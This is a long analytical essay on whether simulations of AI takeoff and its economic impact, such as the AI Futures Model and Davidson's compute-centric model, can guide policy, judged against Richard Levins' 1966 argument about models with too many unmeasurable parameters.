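# Can simulations of AI takeoff and economic impact inform policy? Levins' objection to models with too many parameters

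## What AI takeoff and economic simulations are

A simulation of AI takeoff is a computer model that projects how capable AI will become and how much it will speed up the research that improves it. An economic simulation uses such a projection to estimate effects on output, wages and employment. Forecasting groups, economists and AI companies build both and offer the results to governments, which must decide whether to slow AI development and how to prepare for its effects on work. In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins argued that a model copying a complex system in full would have too many parameters to measure, and that its results would be meaningless to us. Whether this objection applies to AI simulations depends first on what they contain.

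A model here is a set of equations that represents a system. Its variables are the quantities that the equations calculate and that change as the model runs, such as the leading company's computing power in 2028 or the share of office work that AI performs. Its parameters are the numbers that the modeller must supply beforehand, such as how fast research gets harder. Modellers take some parameters from data and guess the rest.

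Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, though modellers place the endpoints differently. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) measured it from AI that could readily perform 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, to AI that could perform all of them. He expected AI's abilities to grow that much in about three years. He forecast its impact separately, expecting actual deployment to go from 20 percent of tasks to more than 95 percent in about ten years if the AI did what people wanted, because firms adopt technology slowly and the workers it threatens resist. A government worried about losing control of AI needs a simulation of how its abilities grow, while a labour ministry mostly needs one of how it is deployed.

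Most of the models track progress in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company that doubles its training computation and makes its algorithms twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose simulation figures in many of the current policy arguments, marks the course of takeoff with milestones. Three of them matter most:

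- **Automated Coder.** AI for which a leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** AI that can fully automate AI research at the level of the best human researchers.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first definition depends on a choice that a company would make. Test scores don't measure that choice, so the modeller has to pick a measurable proxy. The AI Futures Project first used the time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

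### One run, step by step

A run goes roughly the same way in most of the models. The computer first draws a value for each uncertain parameter from a range set by the modeller. It then projects the two main inputs to AI research, computing power and research labour. In some models these follow a fixed forecast of chip supply and hiring, and in others they depend on how much the simulated economy invests.

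Next, the models calculate how much research effort raises the efficiency of algorithms. They multiply that efficiency by training computation to get effective compute, then use another equation to convert effective compute into capability. Davidson's model measures capability as the share of tasks that AI could perform. The AI Futures Model uses coding ability and research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from their results.

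So far the model only extends trends. The takeoff comes from the next step, in which AI does part of the research, so the following period starts with more research effort than people alone could supply. Davidson guessed that automating 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40 percent by about 1.8. These guesses are slightly higher than simple arithmetic gives. If researchers no longer had to do 40 percent of their work and spent that time on the remaining 60 percent, they would finish it 1.67 times as fast. In his simulations, this feedback shortened takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

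The computer repeats the cycle for each period and records the date at which capability crosses each milestone. It then draws new parameter values and starts again, thousands of times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of dates for each milestone. The spread reflects only the uncertainty that the modeller included in the parameter ranges. Repeating the simulation cannot reveal an error in the equations, because every run uses the same ones.

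Davidson's figures also show how much the result of one run can depend on the parameter values drawn for it. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and could grow a hundredfold. The gap would take a little under six years to close at a steady fivefold a year, and two years at a hundredfold.

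Most of these models assume that ideas get harder to find, so each further doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes more research effort than the last. Economists call growth models of this type semi-endogenous. In them, a one-off rise in research effort raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Lasting growth needs research effort that keeps growing, which AI might supply.

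The other is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which combines several inputs into one output. Its elasticity of substitution is a single number that measures how well more of one input makes up for less of another. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.5 for the tasks in an economy. At that elasticity, unlimited output on half of all tasks, measured by value, would only double total output if output on the other half stayed the same.

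Much of the disagreement about takeoff is about these two pieces. AI speeds up progress by adding research effort, but progress slows as new ideas get harder to find and is limited by the tasks that AI cannot yet do. The parameters determine which effect is larger.

### From biological anchors to the AI Futures Model

Today's models descend from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors because it estimated the computation needed for human-level AI by comparison with the human brain. As Davidson explains it, the core had three factors: a probability distribution over the computation needed to train such an AI with 2020 algorithms, a steady rate at which new ideas reduce that requirement, and the growth of the largest training runs. Human-level AI arrives when the largest training run uses as much computation as is then required. In Cotra's model, AI that was nearly human-level did none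 of the AI research.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which he built while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added that feedback. It also made hardware and algorithms improve in response to research spending rather than at an assumed steady rate, with ideas getting harder to find. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three CES functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes in capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and a general productivity term. Their outputs determine the capital, compute and automation available in the next time step, while labour and general productivity follow paths set outside the model. With the parameter values used at the time, Monte Carlo runs gave a median date of 2045 for AI able to do all cognitive work and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. Those figures are now out of date, but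 later models still use the structure.

One of them is *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It keeps the loop from compute to automation to growth and back to compute, and adds an imaginary planner who divides the world's income between consumption and investment to make a representative household as well off as possible over its lifetime. It therefore focuses more on investment and growth on the way to human-level AI than on the date it arrives. Epoch AI offers the results as a qualitative description of dynamics that are likely to matter and advises against reading them as precise predictions.

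The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, concentrated instead on AI research itself. It replaced the comparison with the brain with measured time horizons, which it extrapolated to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder would need. It tracks research taste separately from coding, so the simulation can continue past the point where AI writes all the code. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) merges the two skills, so METR, which measures the time horizons, treats its model as a forecast of when research automation arrives and not of what follows. METR also complained that a single parameter in the AI Futures Model could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to anchor the model, one based on how much AI speeds up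 software engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

Korinek and his co-authors, who wrote for Anthropic's in-house institute, have the user specify AI progress instead of simulating it. The user sets how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity, and how far it replaces workers as opposed to helping them. The model then calculates growth, wages and unemployment up to 2030. They point out that it omits some of the feedback between research and automation and so cannot generate an explosive acceleration. It complements the takeoff models by working out how a given path of AI would affect an economy.

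### Dates, economic paths and effects of policies

This literature offers policymakers three sorts of result, the best known being forecast dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. The forecasters reached these numbers by combining the AI Futures Model with several simpler extrapolations and their own judgement of what the calculations miss.

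The forecast dates also move quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August he still gave only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and he was the most bullish of the group. The November revision followed METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Lifland and colleagues took this to imply that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7 times. That pace had a probability below 4 percent in even their most aggressive simulation, which was less than three months old. Revising a forecast on new evidence is good practice, but these dates have shifted in less time than it takes to pass a law.

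Economic paths are a different kind of statement because they are conditional. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version of the Korinek model, gives three scenarios for the United States. By 2030, GDP is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the substantial one and 32.4 percent higher in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. A finance ministry can use them to learn what would follow if AI developed in a certain way, but it needs another source to judge how likely that is.

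The newest results estimate a policy's effect by running a simulation with and without it and comparing the dates at which AI reaches a given capability. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. A day later, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the median delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher would be about two months. The next day, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans. Both estimates used the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent.

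This kind of comparison may be more reliable than a predicted date, because some errors affect both runs in the same way and cancel when the modeller subtracts one result from the other. Errors in the part of the model that the rule acts on remain in the difference.

### Who reads the results

US Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (July 2026). The scenario tells a story month by month, with dates based on forecasting models. Vance's reading is evidence that policymakers are interested in the story, and weaker evidence that they are interested in the models. The group wants its forecasts to influence policy. The Axios article covers its plan to delay superintelligence to 2040 through an international deal, and in November the group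 cited its new dates as grounds for an urgent pause or slowdown.

The link from model to policy advice is easier to document inside a company. Anthropic states that its economic model will inform both the research it funds on labour-market disruption and the policies it proposes. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, was already drawing policy advice from the model when it came out in September. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), he argued that growth as fast as in the extreme scenario, more than seven times the present pace, would give governments options that are unimaginable today, and that "policymakers should get ready to spend". His argument depended on that growth arriving, and some of the economists who reviewed the model for Anthropic had thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

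## Levins' argument of 1966 and the dispute over it

Levins wanted to combine population genetics with population ecology. Population geneticists followed the frequencies of genes and usually treated the environment as constant. Population ecologists followed the numbers of several species in a changing environment and left out evolution. By the 1960s, biologists had growing evidence that species can evolve about as quickly as their numbers rise and fall, which made both simplifications risky. A combined science would have to account for genes, ages, physical condition, several species and a varying environment at the same time.

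### The brute-force model

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) first considered building a model that matches a biological system part for part, which he called the naive, brute-force approach. It would take perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations with time lags, and hundreds of parameters. Biologists would have to measure the parameters, solve the equations and compare the predictions with nature.

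Levins argued that in a model with too many parameters, some would still be only vaguely defined and many would take a lifetime each to measure. He thought the equations could not be solved on paper and would be too much for even a good computer. Even if someone solved them, the answer would consist of "quotients of sums of products of parameters" and would have no meaning for us.

Levins used "meaning" narrowly, for what a person can learn by reading the formula that solves an equation. Suppose a population settles at K(1 − p/r), where K is the number of animals the environment can support, r is their growth rate and p is the rate at which predators remove them. A reader can see that more predation lowers the population and faster growth raises it. Now suppose that ten species compete, and that each slows the growth of all the others in proportion to its numbers. Algebra still gives an exact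 formula for where each population settles, but it is a fraction whose top and bottom are each a sum of 3,628,800 products, with up to ten parameters in each product. Nobody could tell by reading it whether protecting one species would help or harm another.

A computer gives a number instead of a formula, but Levins did not think this was much better. *A strategy to what end?* (Hasnes-Beninson 2024), a historical study of the 1966 paper, quotes a 1970 essay in which Levins wrote that a computed solution "would simply be a number". Because the parameters no longer appear in it, the number doesn't show how the result would change if one of them were different.

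The 1966 paper names nobody who had built a brute-force model. Historians and philosophers usually think the target was systems ecology, especially its advocate Kenneth Watt. Systems ecologists listed every factor that might affect a population, measured the effects, used statistics to find the important ones and fitted equations to those. Watt wanted to run the equations on computers and use the results to manage natural resources. He was therefore offering governments much the same thing that AI modellers offer them now.

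Most of the evidence that Levins had Watt in mind comes from his review, two years later, of Watt's textbook *Ecology and Resource Management*. According to Hasnes-Beninson, Levins objected that a model claiming to be universal must leave room for every variable that is ever important, and that the interactions between parts would greatly outnumber the parts. He was objecting to the ambition to build such a model, and did not think that Watt had built one. In 1966 he had cited Watt's earlier work on fisheries as an example of sensible simplification, so "brute force" is a better description of what systems ecologists promised than of what Watt had done.

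### What a modeller gives up

A good model would be general, realistic and precise. Levins did not define these terms, but roughly, a general model fits many systems, a realistic one rests on assumptions close to what really happens, and a precise one specifies its equations and predictions exactly. He argued that no manageable model could maximize all three, and that biologists coped by sacrificing one.

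Fishery biologists sacrificed generality. They worked on a particular stock of fish, kept only the parameters that mattered to its short-term behaviour, measured those fairly accurately and computed testable predictions. Physicists who moved into biology tended to sacrifice realism. They used general equations for predators and prey that left out time lags, the animals' physical condition and the effect of crowding, and hoped that the errors would cancel or stay small, as they do when a physicist ignores friction. Levins and his collaborator Robert MacArthur sacrificed precision. They assumed only that a curve rises or falls, or which way it bends, and their predictions were comparisons, for instance between island and mainland animals.

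A model that gives up realism can still be useful. Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, gives the example of Motoo Kimura, who asked in 1968 how often mutations with no effect on survival spread through a whole population. If N animals each carry two copies of a gene, and each copy mutates at a rate u per generation, then 2Nu new mutations appear in every generation. Each has a 1/(2N) chance of eventually spreading to every animal. Multiplying the two gives a rate of u, which doesn't depend on the size of the population. The model is unrealistic because hardly any mutation is perfectly neutral, but biologists can compare real data with its predictions. In 1991 McDonald and Kreitman compared genetic differences within and between two species of fruit fly, found a pattern that neutral mutation would not produce, and concluded that natural selection was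 at work.

The AI simulations are not brute-force models in Levins' sense, because they do not try to represent every researcher and every chip. Most takeoff models instead give up generality, describing one industry over a few years and producing dates. In this they resemble the fishery models Levins discussed, but the fishery biologists had measured their parameters. An AI modeller who has to guess an important parameter gets an equally exact answer with less evidence to support it.

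Levins also proposed a way to limit the number of parameters. Many low-level details affect the outcome only through a few higher-level quantities, which he called sufficient parameters. In the equations of population genetics, for example, a single quantity, fitness, represents everything that an animal's genes do to its body. Using such quantities loses information, because many different combinations of details give the same value. A modeller cannot tell from fitness alone whether an animal does well because it escapes predators or because it digests its food better. Finding out requires a subordinate model that connects fitness to its causes.

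Effective compute has the same advantage and the same drawback. For forecasting capability, it may not matter whether a rise in effective compute comes from more computation or from better algorithms. But anyone estimating the effect of a compute cap has to separate the two, because the cap acts directly on computation.

### Robust and fragile results

Even a simple, flexible model contains assumptions made for convenience, and a result may depend on one of them. Levins' remedy was to study the same problem with several models that share a core assumption but differ in their simplifications. If all the models give similar results, those results probably don't depend on any one simplification, and Levins called them robust. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Taylor (2000), in *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, compares this to old advice for left-wing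 readers of mainstream newspapers.

Levins illustrated it with the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning that they tolerate a wide range of conditions. His first model has two kinds of environment. For example, a specialist might leave two offspring in wet conditions and 0.2 in dry ones, while a generalist leaves one in either. If every animal meets wet and dry patches equally often during its life, the specialist does better, averaging 1.1 offspring to the generalist's 1. If whole years are wet or dry, the results multiply from one generation to the next, so after one wet year and one dry year the specialists fall to 0.4 (2 × 0.2) of their original number, while the number of generalists is unchanged.

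His second model replaces the two environments with a continuous range and gives the species a fixed total of fitness to spread across it. When conditions vary over time, the species does best by spreading fitness in proportion to how often each condition occurs, so a more variable environment again favours a broader niche. Both models identify the best possible population but leave out heredity, so their agreement could not show whether evolution would produce that population. Levins therefore added a third model, with a simple genetic system that restricts which populations are possible, and it led to the same conclusion.

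For a fragile result he turned to the logistic equation, the standard description of a population that grows quickly at first and levels off:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

Here x is the size of the population, r is its growth rate when it is small, and K is the level at which growth stops. Levins reported that when K varies with the environment, a high r leads to a smaller average population. Egbert Leigh had found the same in a model of many predators and prey that has no K. Levins thought that the two results agreed because they had a single cause. In each model, a high r speeds up both the recovery of a small population and the crash of one that has grown too large. Nobody intended the second effect when defining r, and whether it occurs in nature depends on how the animals use their resources.

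He added that one more term could reverse the result. Suppose that predators remove a fixed fraction p of the population in each period, so that the equation becomes

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K − px

With K constant, the population now settles at K(1 − p/r). If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, a population with a growth rate of 0.2 settles at 500, and one with a growth rate of 0.5 settles at 800. Without the predators both would settle at 1,000. A higher growth rate now goes with a larger population, because fast breeders replace their losses more easily.

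Levins gave no derivation of the original claim, and it is more fragile than he said. Substituting u = 1/x turns the logistic equation into du/dt = r(1/K − u), so u moves towards 1/K at the rate r. If K spends half its time at 500 and half at 1,500, a population that grows very slowly hardly responds to the changes, so u stays near the average of 1/500 and 1/1,500, and x stays near 750. A population that grows very fast follows K up and down and averages close to 1,000. In this case fast growth raises the average without any predators. A reader can work this out in a few lines because the equation is so short, but a mistaken claim about a simulation with dozens of equations would be much harder to catch.

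### Must a modeller choose?

Orzack and Sober (1993), a biologist and a philosopher, made the best-known attack on Levins' argument. In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, they complained that Levins had neither defined his three properties nor shown why they conflict. They supplied definitions, which Plutynski quotes. One model is more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it includes more variables known to have an effect. A model is precise if it predicts specific values.

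With these definitions, they could show that the three aims need not conflict. A population that grows without limit follows dN/dt = rN, where N is its size. Adding a term for crowding gives dN/dt = rN + αN². The longer equation is more general, because it covers populations that crowding holds back as well as every case the shorter one covers, which the modeller can recover by setting α to zero. It is more realistic, because it includes one more real influence. It is also just as precise, because it too predicts specific values once the modeller has put numbers in.

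Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that he had never denied this. He had said that a modeller cannot maximise all three properties together, so a poor model can still be improved in all three. Improving one property has to worsen another only when the model is already about as good as current knowledge allows. If extra terms always improved every property, he asked, "why would anyone ever stop adding terms?"

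He also rejected the idea that zero is just another value for α. Suppose r is 0.1. The population levels off at 1,000 if α is −0.0001 and at 100,000 if α is −0.000001, but it never levels off if α is zero. A biologist therefore has to find out whether crowding matters at all, and do the same for every other influence added to the equation, work that may take years.

Adding variables does not always make a model more realistic. Levins' example was plant growth. The statement that plants need nutrients is vague but true. A modeller who replaces "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium adds detail but makes the model worse, because leaving out nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium implies that they matter less. An AI modeller takes the same risk by replacing "research ability" with coding and research taste. That split improves the model only if other parts of the job, such as managing a team or noticing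 that an experiment has gone wrong, belong under those two headings or make little difference.

Later defenders of Levins moved the argument away from logic. In *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2003), Jay Odenbaugh argued that Orzack and Sober had refuted a claim that Levins never made. He read the trade-off as pragmatic, arising because biological systems are complicated and people have limited ability to measure, compute and understand. Orzack was not persuaded, and the closing paragraph of the 1966 paper gives him some support, since it calls the three properties "contradictory desiderata". But the pragmatic reading fits the text better, because the same sentence also mentions a mind that can cope with only a few variables at a time, and the three objections to the brute-force model are all about what people can do.

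Reading the conflict as practical rather than logical also makes Levins' argument more useful and easier to overturn. A logical conflict would always hold, whereas a practical one can weaken as instruments and computers improve. An objection that was decisive in 1966 may therefore have little force against a simulation built in 2026.

Orzack and Sober had another worry, which still has some merit. If modellers simply pursue different virtues, each can claim to be answerable only to their own standards, and nobody has to decide which model is best. They wanted scientists to compare models by their assumptions and their fit to the data. Plutynski agrees that Levins' view would be unacceptable if it made the choice of model a matter of taste, but she does not think it does. In her account, different models answer different questions on the way to testing a theory. This is a good defence of using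 several models, but it does not help when two forecasters give different dates for the same event, since they are answering the same question and at least one of them is wrong.

### Can false models support a true conclusion?

Orzack and Sober were just as critical of robust results. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft 2010) quotes their verdict that the idea "lacks proper definition". Orzack and Sober considered three cases. If one of several models is known to be true, and all of them imply a result, then the result is true. If every model is known to be false, the models' agreement proves nothing, because false premises can lead to a false conclusion as easily as to a true one. Agreement also proves nothing if nobody knows whether any of the models is true. Since Levins held that all models are partly false, his method seemed to fall under the second case.

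Levins answered that this treats each model as a single statement that is either true or false, when a model has parts. The models share a core, C, and differ in their simplifications, V1, V2, V3 and so on. If C implies the result R when combined with any one of these simplifications, then C implies R provided that at least one of them holds. If the list covers every admissible possibility, one of them must hold, so C implies R by itself.

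The logic is sound, but it needs a complete list, which nobody has outside mathematics. Levins accepted this and claimed only that a wider range of simplifications gives more confidence that C usually implies R. The modellers choose that range. Taylor points out that nature does not determine which competing models scientists compare, and that scientists may go for a long time without considering an alternative. Modellers who trained together and read the same papers could produce ten variants that all leave out the same thing.

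The argument also does not establish whether C is true. Levins wrote that scientists use evidence when they choose the core and again when they test what follows from it. So Orzack and Sober were right that agreement between models is not in itself evidence about the world, but it can show which assumption a conclusion depends on, as Levins argued. For example, if several models of AI progress share an equation for research progress and all predict a fast takeoff, the next step is to check that equation.

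Philosophers still disagree about whether robustness adds anything beyond this. In *Robustness Analysis* (2006), Michael Weisberg defended the method against the charge that it is a way of confirming claims without observation, and argued that robust theorems have some confirmation. Others have replied that agreement among models can confirm only claims about the models. Taylor thinks "robustness" was an unfortunate word because it makes a result sound solid, whereas Levins regarded every truth in science as provisional.

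### What computers have changed

Nobody appears to have applied Levins' argument to simulations of AI progress in print. If the pragmatic reading is right, how strongly the argument counts against these simulations depends on which of the old limits remain.

Computers have largely removed the problem of equations that nobody can solve, because a program can calculate the state of a system one small step at a time even when no formula for it exists. Levins had no access to a computer when he wrote the 1966 paper. Hasnes-Beninson reports that he did not use computers in his work until the mid-1970s, even though a close colleague at the university he had joined was a pioneer of simulation.

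In an undated draft in his archive, Levins conceded that computers make it fairly easy to solve very complex problems, but objected that this "does not usually provide an understanding of the reasons for the observed dynamics". Hasnes-Beninson applies this to policy, arguing that someone who does not know why a model makes a prediction cannot know in advance when the prediction will fail, and that a decision based on it is hardly an informed one.

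That is too strict as a general rule. People sensibly rely on weather forecasts without understanding them, because a long record shows how often the forecasts are right. Takeoff models have no such record, since no takeoff has been completed. A policy also creates conditions that the past data do not cover. According to Taylor, a model that merely fits the observations supports the prediction that past patterns will continue, but predicting what happens in a new situation also requires separate evidence for the background conditions that the model takes for granted. A model could match every past AI release and still be wrong about the effects of a waiting period, because no company was under such a rule at the time of those releases.

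Modellers can recover some of the missing reasons by switching off one mechanism or changing one parameter and seeing how the result moves. One example is Davidson's estimate of how much AI's own research shortens takeoff, which a policymaker can understand without reading any equations. The method gets harder as the model grows, because the effect of one parameter may depend on the values of others. With 30 parameters and only a high and a low value for each, there are more than a billion combinations. A fast computer might run them all, but somebody would still have to make sense of the results.

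The problem of measurement has hardly changed since 1966. In a community of 30 species, describing the effect of each species on every other and on itself takes 900 numbers. These are easy enough to understand in a table, since each entry is the effect of one species on another. If the effect of one species on a second depends on which third species is present, there are 27,000 numbers. Biologists would still have to measure each one in the field, and faster computers do not speed up that work. Levins warned that even if they measured every number equally well, a more complex model might predict less accurately, because its results are often more sensitive to small errors. He thought the very large models of his day had been no more precise than simpler ones.

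Simulation makes the problem worse in one respect. Levins and MacArthur could work with a curve knowing only that it rose. To run a simulation, the modeller has to choose an equation for the curve and enter numbers, or at least a range for the computer to draw from, even when nobody knows more than the curve's direction.

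## Which parameters have been measured and which are guesses

Levins' first objection was that many of a large model's parameters would be vague or take a lifetime to measure. The AI Futures Model is a good test of this because its builders publish their values and explain where they got them. METR, whose own alternative has only eight parameters, counted 33 in the AI Futures Model in February 2026. The August revision added more, including the rate at which AI's help to programmers is growing and the revenue of a company that has just built an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project said at the launch that only some of the values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. How much a bad guess matters depends on the parameter's role in the model.

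### From coding to self-improvement

The model has three stages, which all use the same equations. In the first, AI does a growing share of the coding until the Automated Coder arrives. In the original version, the modeller guesses how long a task an Automated Coder could complete, then extends the trend in METR's time horizons to that length to find how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs. The model assumes that unfinished tasks hold up the finished ones, and that coders working in parallel get in each other's way, so that at the default setting four times as many coders produce only twice as much.

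More code lets a company run more experiments, but experiments also need computing power, and a CES function combines the two. The model multiplies the resulting rate of experiments by research taste to get research effort, R, and then applies this equation:

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × R

Here S is the efficiency of algorithms, R is research effort, and β measures how quickly research gets harder. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R/S^β. If β is 1, a company that has doubled the efficiency of its algorithms needs twice the research effort to keep that efficiency growing at the same percentage rate.

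The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. Coding labour is plentiful by then but computing power for experiments is scarce, so progress depends heavily on choosing the right experiments. The model puts research taste on a human scale where the median researcher scores 1 and the best in a thousand originally scored 3.7. AI's score rises as effective compute grows, and AI replaces each researcher it overtakes.

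In the third stage AI does all the research, and each improvement may make the next one come sooner. Suppose computing power stays fixed and each doubling of efficiency multiplies research taste by 2^m. Growth is then proportional to S^(m − β). If m is 1.2 and β is 1, every doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and progress speeds up until it nears physical limits. If m is 0.8, every doubling takes 15 percent longer, and self-improvement fades unless the company gets more computing power. Lifland's December 2025 estimates gave a 38 percent chance that m exceeds β. Nobody can yet observe m for an AI that does all the research.

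### Four grades of evidence

Few of the parameters have been measured directly. The best known of those few is the time horizon, and even it is imprecise for the newest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test has few very long tasks, and for many of those METR estimated the human working time without timing anyone. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. A trend line through many models is less noisy than the estimate for any one model, but a change in the trend would show up in the newest models.

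Other parameters are slopes that modellers fit to a series of measurements, such as the growth of computing power or the time horizon's doubling time. Fitting a slope still takes judgement. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland looked at the same data and lowered their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

Setting the slope for uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it, took even more judgement. Anthropic's staff surveys put uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. Because an uplift of 1 means no help, the modellers track the excess over 1, which rose from 0.25 to 3 and so doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues explain that one unusually strong model had inflated the last figure, and that correcting for it gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then entered 5 months,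 partly in deference to colleagues who thought the growth was slower.

Many of the remaining values are guesses. One is how much faster research would go if a company had unlimited coding labour but no extra computing power. The modellers' 90 percent range for it ran from 2 times to 201 times. Another is how much research would slow if a company had a tenth of its present computing power for experiments. A company could test this by taking most of a team's computing power away for a few months, but it would have little reason to do so or to publish the result. The modellers' evidence for the gap in research taste between ordinary and top researchers was a survey with 12 responses. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves by about a tenth because of early results from a test by P-Zero Research. Kokotajlo's estimate was already higher, and he did not change it.

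A few parameters are vague in the way that worried Levins most. The model extends the human scale of research taste far beyond any human. If a researcher three standard deviations above the median is 3.7 times as good at choosing experiments, one nine standard deviations above should be about 50 times as good (3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7). Nobody knows whether research ideas 50 times better exist. The time horizon is also vague at great lengths. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in which the AI Futures Project defended an earlier model, distinguishes two meanings. A task's length can be the time people need for it, in which case an AI that can do everything people can do has an infinite time horizon. Length can also stand for difficulty, and then the horizon stays finite because some task will always be out of reach. People who extend the same graph using different meanings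 will disagree about where it goes.

Levins' biologists could in principle have measured their parameters, given enough lifetimes. Some parameters in a takeoff model describe AI that does not exist yet, so nobody can measure them today, and by the time anyone can, the decision the model was supposed to inform may already have been made. AI modellers do have an advantage with the parameters that describe present-day AI, because they can measure them again whenever a new AI model comes out, which happens every few months.

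### The cost of one guess

The time horizon required for an Automated Coder has probably caused the most argument. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The modellers have also argued that about 130 years might be reasonable. If the time horizon doubles every four months, going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, while going from one year to 130 takes seven doublings, or 28 months. A government might therefore be told to expect full coding automation in 2028 or in 2030 depending on the task length required, which nobody knows how to settle.

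This was one reason the AI Futures Project came to prefer uplift for anchoring the model, since the exact threshold for an Automated Coder matters less there. Kokotajlo guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, while the full model implies 32. At his growth rate, the difference is less than four months.

The starting point matters more, and the evidence on it conflicts. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. They also cite an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff with an average of 4, and a private estimate of 1.7 for research work as a whole. Kokotajlo chose 2, which leads to an Automated Coder in May 2028. Starting from 4 would bring that date forward by about eight months, while 1.2 would delay it by about a year and 1.04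 by nearly two.

Staff surveys are weak support for a number with so much influence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and its coarse questions, as well as how Anthropic had framed them, and noted that people answering similar surveys had misjudged how much AI helped. But researchers can at least run a better study of present-day uplift, whereas they cannot observe the time horizon of an AI that nobody has built. The new method therefore bases more of the forecast on something they can check.

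### Why past data cannot settle the curve

Extending a trend also requires a choice of curve. Suppose the time horizon doubles in the next four months. On one curve, every later doubling also takes four months. On another, each takes 10 percent less time than the last. Three doublings take 12 months on the first curve and 10.8 on the second, while ten take 40 and 26. On the second curve, any number of doublings takes less than 40 months in total, so within that time the AI can complete tasks of any length.

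These curves would be hard to distinguish using measurements from the first year. After 10.8 months, the faster one is ahead by a factor of only 1.2, while the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 times the lower end. Statisticians call a parameter non-identifiable when different values of it fit the data equally well, which is effectively the case here.

The longer record does not settle whether the doubling time keeps getting shorter either. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, and since 2024 it has grown faster. That fits both a doubling time that shortened once, in 2024, and one that is still shortening. The speed-up might also come from faster growth in computing power or from AI's help with the research, in which case the model would count the same effect twice if it also put a bend in the curve. METR's series joins three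 benchmarks with different properties, so some of the apparent bend could come from the joins.

The data help so little that the choice depends on argument. The *Response* offers two reasons to expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the last. First, an AI that surpasses people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and a curve with constant doublings never reaches one. Second, long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do, so an AI that can work for a thousand years should need to learn little more to work for two thousand. The first argument is sound if length means human working time and the AI can eventually do everything people do, but the doubling time could still stay constant for years and shorten only near the end.

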